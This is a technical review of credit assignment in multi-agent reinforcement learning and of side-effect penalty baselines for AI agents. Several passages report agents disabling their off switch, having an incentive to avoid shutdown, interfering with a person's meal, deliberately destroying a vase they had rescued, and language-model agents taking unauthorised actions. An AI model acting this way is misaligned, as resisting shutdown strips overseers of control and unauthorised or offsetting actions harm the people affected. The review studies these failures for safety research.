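A critic is hard to train because its target includes the returns from later steps, which it has to estimate itself and which change whenever any agent's policy changes. Castellini and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the policy average to the reward of each step. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, calculates the aristocrat utility for every step and uses the discounted sum from the current step onward as the signal in the policy gradient.

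If the designer doesn't know the reward function, a variant called Dr.ReinforceR trains a network to predict it. This is an ordinary prediction problem, because the program observes the true reward after every step and the reward for a given state and joint action doesn't change during training.

Castellini and colleagues tested both versions on two tasks in a 10-by-10 grid, with teams of three to eight agents and ten runs per method. In one task, the agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks. Dr.Reinforce, which was given the reward function, learned well with every team size. Dr.ReinforceR matched it with three agents and fell behind in larger teams, but still beat COMA. In the other task, the agents had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. Dr.ReinforceR came close to Dr.Reinforce, while COMA did worse than independent learners in teams of five or eight.

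The researchers also compared the networks' predictions with the true values. COMA's critic generally had larger errors than the reward network, especially in the landmark task. The reward network was less accurate on randomly chosen states and actions than on those in its training data, and in the landmark task this gap widened as teams grew. Computing a policy average requires estimates for such rarely chosen actions.

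Castellini and colleagues' proof that their method adds no bias has a gap. They treat the whole sum of subtracted averages as independent of the agent's current action, but the averages for later steps depend on later states, which the current action helps determine.

Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms. On the next step, the team will earn 10 in one room and nothing in the other, whatever the agent does there. The agent's aristocrat utility is therefore zero in both rooms, so it gets no credit for choosing the room worth 10. More generally, each later aristocrat utility averages zero over the agent's policy, so an action whose benefits come only later earns no credit on average. This matters little in the landmark task, where moving towards a landmark can raise the reward immediately. COMA doesn't have this problem, because Q includes later rewards.

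### Drawing the default from past actions

COMA averages over a list of possible actions, but no such list exists when an action is a continuous value such as a steering angle. SAFE, which Huang tested on simulated cars, instead uses one randomly drawn past action as the default. As the agent settles into a way of driving, the defaults come to resemble what it usually does. After 100,000 episodes in a scenario with three cars, the defaults were mostly slight left turns for two cars and mostly driving straight ahead for the third, which matched how the cars avoided the oncoming traffic.

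The argument for zero bias is the proof above. The default comes from storage, so the subtracted term doesn't depend on the action the agent has just taken. Huang then treats a deterministic policy as the limit of a random policy as its randomness goes to zero.

This argument would work equally well for a fixed default, or for an average over actions drawn at random from the current policy. Errors in the subtracted term don't bias the update as long as the draws don't depend on the action taken. This contradicts Huang, who says that sampling introduces bias because the critic's estimates for the sampled actions are too inaccurate.

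It is also unclear how a term that doesn't contain the agent's action could have produced SAFE's gains, which Huang attributes to more accurate credit. The usual way to train a deterministic policy is to shift its action in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. Such a term doesn't change with the action, so it can neither bias this update nor make it less noisy.

The gains themselves are large. The table shows the share of test drives that ended in a collision.

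| Cars and obstacles | SAFE | COMA | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cars, 1 obstacle | 2.9% | 85.9% | 4.8% |
| 3 cars, 2 obstacles | 6.7% | 99.3% | 75.9% |
| 5 cars, 2 obstacles | 8.2% | 100% | 98.1% |
| 7 cars, 2 obstacles | 9.1% | 42.3% | 50.0% |

QMIX combines a separate value for each agent into a team value. The comparison favours SAFE, because its cars could steer at any angle while the other methods' cars had only five coarse commands, such as changing lane or speeding up. Huang therefore also ran the three-car scenario with a version of COMA that could steer freely, and SAFE still did much better.

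In the same scenario, using the critic's estimate for one sampled default gave better results than averaging its estimates for 30, 50, 80 or 100 sampled defaults. Huang attributes this to bias from the extra samples. However, averaging more draws reduces noise without changing the expected value, so it should do at least as well as a single draw. With so few runs, the difference may be partly due to chance.

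### Checking credit by replaying a wildfire

Researchers usually judge a critic by how well it predicts the team's return or how well the agents it trains perform. Neither measure shows whether the credit for each action is right. To check this, Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built FLARE, a simulator that can go back to any moment of a fire and continue with a different action.

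Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire that spreads at random over a 64-by-64 grid. Each agent has 20 possible actions, which combine a move with a way of fighting the fire, such as wetting a cell or clearing a strip of ground. The burn score is the time each cell burned, up to a cap, averaged over the map.

To calculate a difference reward, the simulator replays one step without the agent's firefighting and measures how much more burns. The agent's move, the other agents' actions and the chance events stay the same. Moghaddasi compared three defaults in 256 test cases under an earlier version of the rules, and all three gave the same reward. One deleted only the firefighting, one replaced the whole action with the same move and no firefighting, and one made the agent stay where it was.

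Keeping the chance events the same is a technique called common random numbers. Suppose a gust of wind decides whether the fire jumps a road. If the gust occurs in the replay but not in the original, the difference between the two will mostly reflect the wind. If it occurs in both or in neither, most of its effect cancels. For the outcomes X with the action and Y without it,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

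When X and Y depend on separate random events, their covariance is zero and the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. Sharing the events makes X and Y rise and fall together, so the covariance term cancels most of the noise. If each outcome has a variance of 100 and their correlation is 0.99, the variance of the difference falls from 200 to 2.

In a test on 32 saved moments, Moghaddasi found that using separate random events instead of shared ones made the variance of the difference reward 934 times larger. Firefighting can never increase burning in this simulator, yet 47% of the rewards were negative with separate events, compared with none with shared events. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026), which applies shared events to training language-model agents, traces the technique to work on simulation from 1992 and a method for comparing policies from 2000.

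Moghaddasi trained agents with four signals, using the same learning algorithm and eight random seeds for each, and tested every trained team on the same 30 new fires. Lower scores are better. The last column shows results after two rule changes, which limited the ground crews' water and let them start firebreaks from burned ground.

| Signal | What each agent receives | Burn score | With both rule changes |
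|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The team reward | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Difference reward | The burning its own firefighting prevented in that step | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| Local reward | The number of cells it treated in or next to the fire | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| COMA-style credit | The critic's estimate for its action minus the policy average | 27.0% | not tested |

The difference reward beat each of the other signals in all eight pairs of runs with the same seed. Its lead over the shared reward was 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 7.7). A second round of training under the original rules gave 19.3%, compared with 26.6% for the shared reward. The local reward helped less because it rewards agents for duplicating each other's work and for treating cells where treatment prevents no burning.

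COMA-style credit did no better than the shared reward, even though it too gives each agent its own signal. This may have been because the program kept the scores that determine the action probabilities between −10 and 10. In four of the eight runs, every score the researcher checked had gone beyond these limits, so the policy could no longer change. But removing the limits gave a burn score of 27.3%, and additionally training the critic on replayed outcomes of actions the agents didn't take gave 26.9%. In a small trial, giving the critic a separate output for each type of agent didn't help either.

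Moghaddasi then examined the critics from the four runs in which the policy could still change. At eight moments for each critic, the simulator replayed each agent's 20 actions to the end of the fire 16 times, with the same 16 sets of random events for every action. The critics predicted the team's return well, with an R² of 0.91 to 0.95, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large. At earlier moments in the fires, with 64 replays per action, it was 20 to 42 times too large. These figures probably understate the error, because noise makes the credit measured by replay look bigger than it is.

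A critic can predict returns well and still be this wrong about credit because the return depends much more on the state of the fire than on one agent's next action. One critic's predictions of the return were typically off by about 0.012, while the typical credit of an action, measured in the replays, was about 0.00014, some 80 times smaller. The critic also learned only from the results of the actions that agents took, so its estimates for the other 19 actions at any moment relied on data from other moments. Even a perfect fit to the actions taken would not determine those estimates.

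The excessive size of COMA-style credit doesn't by itself explain why it failed. The learning algorithm rescales credit in every batch, so a constant factor would have had no effect. Whether the critics ranked the actions correctly matters more, but the study couldn't determine this. Even 256 replays per action, which Moghaddasi ran for one critic, left too much noise to rank the actions reliably. Each critic ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, which is indirect evidence that the rankings were poor. Untrained critics did the same, so training had not made the critics distinguish between the agents.

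The difference reward in FLARE counts only the burning prevented in the current step. Building a firebreak that stops the fire ten steps later therefore gets no reward for stopping it, and in one fire that Moghaddasi examined, the trained crews preferred wetting cells at the edge of the fire. Moving towards the fire still increases a crew's return, because the learning algorithm adds the rewards from later steps. With "no firefighting" as a fixed default, those later rewards don't average zero, whereas they would if the default were the policy's average behaviour.

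### Rerunning a conversation between language models

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes two methods for teams as leave-one-out, but each leaves out something different.

Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization, the Thinker-Solver method of Li and colleagues, computes its baseline by leaving out an agent. The no-bias proof applies to the Thinker's baseline because the Solver answers alone, without seeing the Thinker's current message.

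Li and colleagues compared the method with the shared reward on AMC23, a set of competition problems. The method raised one model's accuracy from 25% to 35% but lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. With a different training algorithm, it lowered a third model's accuracy on MATH500 from 87.0% to 84.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues' replay method, C3, assigns credit to individual messages. It samples several messages that an agent might write at a given point and has the rest of the team finish the task several times from each one. A message's credit is its average score minus the average score of the other sampled messages. If the messages are four plans that lead to a correct answer 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, the best plan gets a credit of 75 − 25 = 50 percentage points.

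This is a policy-average baseline calculated from samples, because the alternatives come from the agent's own policy. Leaving a message out of its own baseline satisfies the condition of the no-bias proof. The method needs no critic, because the results of the alternatives are observed.

Removing an agent shows whether the team needed it, whereas comparing its possible messages shows whether this message was better than what the agent usually writes. Chen and colleagues measured the gap between these two baselines on 150 mathematics questions with a team of three, where a correct answer earned 1. The score without the first agent's message differed from the average score over its possible messages by about 0.16 in absolute value. Part of this difference would be sampling noise. Replacing the message with a fixed placeholder instead of deleting it made no detectable difference.

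Another test measured how well C3 ranks messages, using a separate set of 16 continuations per message as a reference. With four continuations, C3's rankings correlated with the reference at 0.69. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached only 0.29, and four times as much data did not close the gap. Two independent sets of 16 continuations correlated at 0.73, so C3 was close to the best score possible on this test.

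Training with C3 raised a two-agent team's accuracy on MATH500 to 82.8%, compared with 74.5% when all messages in a conversation shared one score and 69.3% with a critic that estimated one value for each point in the conversation. These are averages over five runs, with messages limited to 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

The advantage nearly disappeared when messages could be four times as long. C3 reached 89.5% and the critic-based method 88.9%, while the model scored 88.5% before any of this training. C3 still used 37% fewer tokens in training than the critic-based method, because it rewrites only the part of the conversation that follows the message.

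Rerunning is less informative about the first message when the chain of agents is longer. When Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half, the rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten, mainly because the first agent's choice of message made less difference to the final answer. In the longest chain, the first agent only restated the problem, and nine others worked on it afterwards.

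## Which point of comparison should a side-effect penalty use?

In experiments so far, side-effect penalties have worked best when they compare the world with what it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action. If the penalty uses the world's starting state instead, the agent may interfere with other people, and if it uses a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. Other failures come from how the designer measures distance from the baseline, so changing the baseline doesn't fix them.

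### Three baseline states

Let sₜ be the state of the world at step t. Let sₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the state at step t if the agent had acted normally for the first k steps and then done nothing.

| Baseline | Baseline state at step t | What the agent did in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | Nothing yet, because no time has passed |
| Initial inaction | sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | Only no-ops since the start |
| Stepwise inaction | sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | The same as in reality, except for a no-op at the last step |

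Suppose a robot starts work at noon and moves a chair at 12:10, and it is now 12:30. With the starting-state baseline, the robot receives a penalty for the chair and also for the hands of the wall clock, which have moved since noon. With the initial inaction baseline, the clock doesn't count because it would have moved anyway, but the robot keeps receiving a penalty for the chair until someone puts it back. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot received a penalty for the chair once, at 12:10, and now receives none.

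*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adopted in a later version of their paper. Turner and colleagues link each baseline to an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world already suited them when the agent began, and the initial inaction baseline assumes that events already under way would make it suit them. The stepwise inaction baseline assumes that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. If someone moves a lamp to the chair's new place, the other two baselines penalize the robot for that change, but the stepwise inaction baseline does not.

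Armstrong and Levinstein used a baseline in which nobody ever switched the AI on. This differs slightly from the initial inaction baseline, in which the AI is on but does nothing, because even an idle AI can affect people. To narrow the gap, they suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people outside can't see whether it is active. Any visible difference between the two worlds then comes from the AI's decisions, not its existence.

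### Three ways to measure the distance

Krakovna and colleagues compared three deviation measures. Two of them use reachability, which is how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

Here N is the number of steps it takes to reach the state. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a state two steps away has a reachability of about 0.98. With a γ of 1 (the "undiscounted" version), reachability depends only on the chance of ever reaching the state. The measures below use s′ₜ for the baseline state.

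- Unreachability is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), or how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state.
- Relative reachability is the average over all states s of max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0), or how much less reachable the world's possible states have become.
- Attainable utility is the average over a set of reward functions r of |V_r(s′ₜ) − V_r(sₜ)|, where V_r is the highest return the agent could earn if r were its reward. It measures how far the agent's ability to pursue other goals has changed.

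The choice matters in a room with two vases, which has four possible states depending on which vases are intact. An agent that breaks one vase can't return to the starting state, so with a starting-state baseline, that state's unreachability is 1. Breaking the second vase leaves it at 1, so the extra damage adds no penalty. With undiscounted relative reachability, breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, for a deviation of 0.5, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a deviation of 0.75.

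The formula for relative reachability counts only losses, because of the "max", while the formula for attainable utility counts both gains and losses. Krakovna and colleagues call the first version truncated and the second absolute, and they tried both versions of each measure.

### The sushi belt

In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right each time the agent acts. If the sushi reaches the end of the belt, a hungry person eats it. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there by a route that leaves the sushi alone or by an equally long one that pushes the sushi off the belt.

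When the person eats the sushi, every state with uneaten sushi becomes unreachable. With a starting-state baseline, relative reachability penalizes the agent for this loss, even though the agent didn't cause it. The agent can lower its penalty by interfering: it pushes the sushi off the belt, which leaves the person without a meal. With either inaction baseline, the person also eats the sushi in the counterfactual, so the agent gets no penalty for letting it happen.

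A smaller penalty weight β doesn't prevent interference here. The agent reaches the goal just as quickly whether or not it interferes, so even a tiny penalty determines its choice.

### The vase on the belt

In another world, a similar belt carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and each episode lasts 20 steps.

Suppose the vase would break at step 4 if nobody touched it, but the agent takes it off the belt at step 2. The agent can then leave the vase off the belt, or walk round it and push it back on at step 6, so that it breaks at step 8. For simplicity, let the penalty for each step be 2 if the vase is broken in only one of the two worlds being compared, 1 if the vase is merely in different places, and 0 otherwise.

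| Total reward minus total penalty | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never touch the vase | 0 − 37 = −37 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Take it off and leave it there | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 36 = 14 | 50 − 1 = 49 |
| Take it off, then put it back | 50 − 33 = 17 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 2 = 48 |

With the initial inaction baseline, the agent receives a reward of 50 at step 2. It is penalized 1 at each of steps 2 and 3, because its vase is beside the belt while the imagined one is still on it. At step 4, the imagined vase breaks and the penalty rises to 2. If the agent leaves its own vase intact, this penalty applies for each of the remaining 17 steps, for a total of 36. If it puts the vase back on the belt, the penalty ends at step 8, when both vases are broken, and the total is 10. The agent therefore does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward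 and then destroying the vase, which is an example of offsetting.

A smaller β doesn't help here either. By step 3, the agent has already earned its 50 and can't lose it, so any positive penalty favours breaking the vase.

With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for moving the vase and no penalty for leaving it in its new position. Putting it back would add another penalty of 1. The simplified penalty doesn't count the breakage at step 8, because by then a no-op would no longer save the vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore extend the comparison with inaction rollouts.

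Lindner and colleagues trace offsetting to an omission in the task reward. Designers usually reward an event that shows the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt, rather than the consequences that made the task worthwhile, such as having an intact vase afterwards. A penalty with an initial inaction baseline counts those consequences as side effects.

One proposed remedy is to keep the initial inaction baseline but reward the agent for as long as the task remains complete. In the example above, an extra 3 points for each further step with the vase off the belt would raise the total for leaving it there from 14 to 68, and the total for putting it back only from 40 to 49. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no clear point of completion, and that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to accept other damage. The agent would also have a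 reason to avoid being shut down, since it would keep earning rewards after finishing.

Preventing all offsetting isn't ideal either, because an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is good when it reverses a step taken on the way to the goal and bad when it reverses the result. None of the three baselines makes this distinction.

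### When the measure is at fault

In a third world, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses this world to test language-model agents, reports that the short path earns 45 points and the longer one 43. A hidden score that includes the damage is 35 for the short path and still 43 for the longer one. To make the agent prefer the longer path, a penalty must therefore subtract over 2 points more from the short path than from the longer one.

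Unreachability doesn't penalize pushing the box into the corner more than pushing it to the right, whichever baseline it uses. After a push to the right, the agent can push the box back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state. Both pushes therefore receive the maximum deviation of 1. Relative reachability penalizes the corner push more because that push makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable.

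The deviation measure can also prevent a problem that the baseline would cause. With undiscounted, truncated relative reachability, the agent in the vase world has nothing to offset. While the vase is intact, the agent can still reach every state with a broken vase, so it has lost no options compared with the imagined world. The absolute version counts the extra options as a deviation, so it penalizes the agent for keeping the vase intact. With discounting, even the truncated version gives a small penalty, because states with a broken vase are a few steps further away.

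### How the combinations performed

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations with tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimated returns for every action in every state. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes. The share of random actions fell from 100% to zero over the first 9,000, and the agent relied entirely on its estimates for the last 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

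| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Interference, except with unreachability | No offsetting | Stuck in the corner only with unreachability |
| Initial inaction | No interference | Offsetting with most measures | Stuck in the corner only with unreachability |
| Stepwise inaction | No interference | No offsetting | Stuck in the corner only with unreachability |

For each combination, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance function that included safety and that the agent never saw. The table therefore shows each combination at its best. Designers would rarely be able to tune β this way for a real task, because if they could write such a function, they would have little need for a side-effect penalty.

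The success of unreachability in the sushi world is misleading because the agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does. The deviation is therefore always 1 and doesn't affect the agent's choice. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna called this an artefact of the grid world.

With the initial inaction baseline in the vase world, undiscounted unreachability and undiscounted, truncated relative reachability avoided offsetting. Truncated attainable utility sometimes avoided it, and the researchers attributed this inconsistency to incomplete learning. All other measures led to offsetting.

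Overall, the best combinations were relative reachability or attainable utility with the stepwise inaction baseline, and undiscounted relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline. The undiscounted version penalizes only irreversible changes, so a designer who also wants to discourage reversible ones needs the stepwise inaction baseline. In another test with the initial inaction baseline, agents disabled their off switch when the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted all changes.

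### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues built the stepwise comparison into a method they call attainable utility preservation. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the task reward, ∅ is the no-op and λ has the role of β. Each i is an auxiliary goal, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest return the agent could earn towards that goal after taking action a. The penalty is therefore the change in the agent's prospects compared with doing nothing for one step, as a fraction of its prospects if it does nothing.

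This scaling makes λ easier to set. In the test worlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, so it can earn nothing more towards the auxiliary goals and the fraction equals 1. Reaching the goal then earns 1 − λ, or 0.33 with the default λ of 0.67. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, but five were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner. None of the goals was specifically about boxes, but a box stuck in a corner makes many states unreachable, which affects how well the agent can achieve many goals.

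The researchers gave the same planning agent three versions of the penalty that differed only in their baseline. The agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person under the starting-state baseline, rescued the vase and put it back on the belt under the initial inaction baseline, and did neither under the stepwise inaction baseline.

### A world with billions of states

These grid worlds have a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a much larger test environment, noted that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds. Relative reachability is especially hard to scale because it compares every state with every other.

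SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. An agent moves around the grid and earns rewards for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red ones. It may destroy green patterns along the way, but doing so doesn't affect its reward.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with just one auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers used its observations to train a neural network that compresses each view of the grid into a single number. This number was the reward for the auxiliary goal. The agent trained for a million steps to earn this reward and for 3.9 million steps on the task with the penalty.

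The table compares this agent with one trained on the task reward alone. It also describes an agent penalized for every cell that differed from its initial state.

| Task | Side effects with attainable utility preservation | Task reward with attainable utility preservation | Result with the starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns (easy) | 27.8% of those without a penalty | Higher than without a penalty | Few side effects, but less reward than with attainable utility preservation |
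| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of that without a penalty | Usually no reward at all |

In the first three tasks, little changes unless the agent changes it, and the starting-state penalty limited side effects well. In the fourth, new cells kept appearing, and the agent with this penalty wandered erratically. This fits the result from the sushi world, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the starting-state penalty also used a different measure, which counts changed cells however easy they are to change back. Turner and colleagues point out that attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent only slightly for moving a crate if it can easily return it.

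The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the grid had developed without the agent. This is close to an initial inaction baseline, although the agent's penalty used a stepwise comparison. Such a baseline is less risky in an evaluation than in a penalty, because an agent that isn't trained on the score has no incentive to improve the score by undoing its own work.

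These results come from the same randomly generated grids the agents had trained on. In another experiment on the easy building task, some agents got a new grid in every episode. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training grids, but even the worst setting of attainable utility preservation caused fewer side effects than training without a penalty. Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than those with one, which surprised the researchers.

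Both inaction baselines also have trouble in large, changing worlds, where a trivial action can have large and unpredictable consequences. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI making breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and votes for a different candidate as a result, who wins. They argue that this shouldn't count as a high impact, and propose comparing only what someone could have predicted in advance. Lindner and colleagues warn that if every ordinary action changes the world this much, a strong penalty will stop the agent from acting at all, while a weak one may allow real damage. In SafeLife, raising the final value of λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

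### Tests since 2025

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, tested a stepwise penalty that counts only losses. They used deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions with a neural network instead of a table. Their grid worlds contain water vats, which the agent can smash to reach its goal sooner. In the simplest world, 3.8% of vats survived without the penalty and 99.5% with it. In a world with two possible routes, the penalty raised the share only from 50% to 67%.

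The penalty also discouraged the agent from helping people. When a person was trapped in a vat on the agent's route, the agent without a penalty freed them in 98.7% of episodes, but only because it smashed the vat to get past. The agent with the penalty freed them in 0.3%. Tong and colleagues raised the rate to 99.8% by adding a reward for improving the other person's situation. Another baseline would not have solved the problem, because the vat is intact and the person is trapped in all three baseline states.

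Researchers have also begun to adapt side-effect penalties to language-model agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, penalise an action by how far several evaluators' scores for it differ from their scores for a cautious default. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* also compares an action with a no-op for a single step, but considers only parts of the world named in a contract, such as financial ledgers and databases. It ignores changes that the agent can quickly and cheaply reverse by itself.

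Other recent work penalises or counts specific kinds of harm instead of measuring distance from a baseline. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do favours that sometimes harmed an absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced the rate of harm in the test's "trap" cases from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%.

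*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) judges side effects by whether the user authorised them. Across 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, 11 language models took an unauthorised action in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. A comparison with inaction would not be enough to identify these actions. An inactive agent sends no email, so a message the user asked for and one sent to the wrong person both count as changes.

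## What does the one-step comparison miss about delayed effects?

A penalty with the stepwise inaction baseline misses damage that appears some time after the action that caused it. Simulating what happens next lets the penalty count this damage when the agent takes that action, but the agent then has no reason to prevent the damage. Researchers have proposed several fixes, but each either brings back a problem that the stepwise baseline had solved or works only for certain tasks.

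### A vase dropped from a tower

Suppose a robot at the top of a tower drops a vase, which hits the ground three steps later. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, 2020) uses a similar case to show the problem. The one-step baseline is what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its latest action. Just after the release, the vase is in the air in the actual world and in the robot's hand in the baseline, but it is intact in both. When the vase hits the ground, it breaks in the baseline too, because it was already falling before the robot's latest action. The robot therefore receives no penalty for breaking it.

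Deviation measures such as attainable utility look ahead to some extent, because they depend on what the agent could still achieve. But they are calculated as if the agent will act as well as possible from the next step onward. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that gets shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns 1 per step. Compared with being shut down, disabling the switch is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with their usual discount factor of 0.996. They calculate that the one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1, because an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next step. In their experiments, the agent using this comparison disabled the switch unless λ was above 1.

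### Simulating what happens next

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows from a state if the agent does nothing from then on. The penalty for an action then takes four steps to calculate:

1. Take the state after the action and the stepwise baseline state, in which the agent did nothing instead.
2. Simulate a series of no-ops from each of them.
3. Work out the value of every simulated state, such as how easily the agent could reach some other state from it.
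4. Average the values along each rollout, giving later states less weight, and apply the deviation measure to the two averages.

Krakovna and colleagues call this average the rollout value:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s) + γ · V(I(s)) + γ² · V(I(I(s))) + …]

Here I(s) is the state that follows s if the agent does nothing. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. In a deterministic world, the same quantity has a recursive form:

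RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))

(The paper prints this line with an extra factor of 1 − γ on the last term, which doesn't match the sum.)

For the falling vase, let V be 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it is broken, and let γ be 0.9. A broken vase stays broken, so its rollout value is 0. The rollout value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 one step before impact, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 two steps before, and 0.271 three steps before, just after the release. If the robot keeps hold of the vase, the rollout value is 1. Letting go therefore brings an immediate penalty of 1 − 0.271 = 0.729. The robot receives no further penalty during the fall, because both rollouts then end with a broken vase.

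The penalty equals γ³, so it shrinks with the delay, and for damage that arrives after 50 steps it would be only 0.005. Turner and colleagues instead compared the two rollouts only once, nine steps into the episode. This is simpler and doesn't discount the damage, but it misses anything that happens later. It was enough to make their agent with rollouts leave the off switch alone.

### The open door and the red light

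Rollouts penalize an agent for starting something harmful. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of why this is not enough. An agent opens the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent receives a penalty for the vase when it opens the door.

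The agent can still save the vase by closing the door behind it. But it was already penalized for the vase when it opened the door, and closing the door doesn't undo that penalty. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the baseline now includes the broken vase. Leaving the door open therefore adds no further penalty, while closing it takes an extra step.

Krakovna's other example is a car that must drive from A to B along a straight road. Once it has accelerated, it keeps moving unless it brakes. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light further along, and the car reaches B one step after the light if it doesn't stop. Suppose the penalty is 10 whenever the pedestrian gets hurt in only one of the two worlds or rollouts being compared, and does not depend on the car's position.

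| Baseline and behaviour | Setting off | At the light | Afterwards | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts: run the light | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Stepwise with rollouts: stop, if only losses count | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Stepwise with rollouts: stop, if all changes count | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Initial inaction: run the light | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Initial inaction: stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

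Under the stepwise baseline, the car receives a penalty of 10 for setting off, because doing nothing afterwards would lead to a collision. Running the light then adds no further penalty. Stopping doesn't remove the first penalty, and if the deviation measure counts all changes, it adds another 10, because the pedestrian is unhurt in the actual world and hurt in the baseline. Even if the measure counts only losses, stopping lowers the car's discounted reward by making it arrive later.

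No value of β makes stopping the best choice. Suppose reaching B earns 50. With a β of 1, running the light earns 40, while stopping earns 40 or 30 and takes longer. With a β of 6, both options have negative value, so the car stays at A even though a safe trip was possible.

In the initial inaction baseline, the car never leaves A, so the pedestrian is never hurt. The car therefore receives a penalty of 10 at every step from the collision onward if it runs the light, and no penalty if it stops.

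In a comment on Krakovna's post, Stuart Armstrong argued from the example that the agent needs to know which changes matter, because killing a pedestrian is bad and startling a pigeon is fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure should handle this. The table supports this reply. Raising the penalty for the collision from 10 to 1,000 would make the car less likely to set off, but with the stepwise baseline a moving car would still have no reason to brake.

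### Why the stepwise baseline can't separate good reversals from bad ones

Krakovna concludes that there is a tradeoff between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. An agent will prevent a delayed effect only if this leaves it better off than letting the effect happen.
2. The task reward doesn't mention the effect, so the advantage has to come from the penalty.
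3. With the stepwise baseline, everything the agent did earlier is part of the baseline. Letting the effect happen by doing nothing adds no penalty, and preventing it adds zero or more.
4. The agent therefore never gains by reversing what it has done, whether or not the designer would want it to.

The one-step comparison keeps the agent from returning a rescued vase to the conveyor belt, but for the same reason it also keeps the agent from closing the door. The penalty compares states of the world, so it can't distinguish changes that were the aim of the task from those that were only steps towards it.

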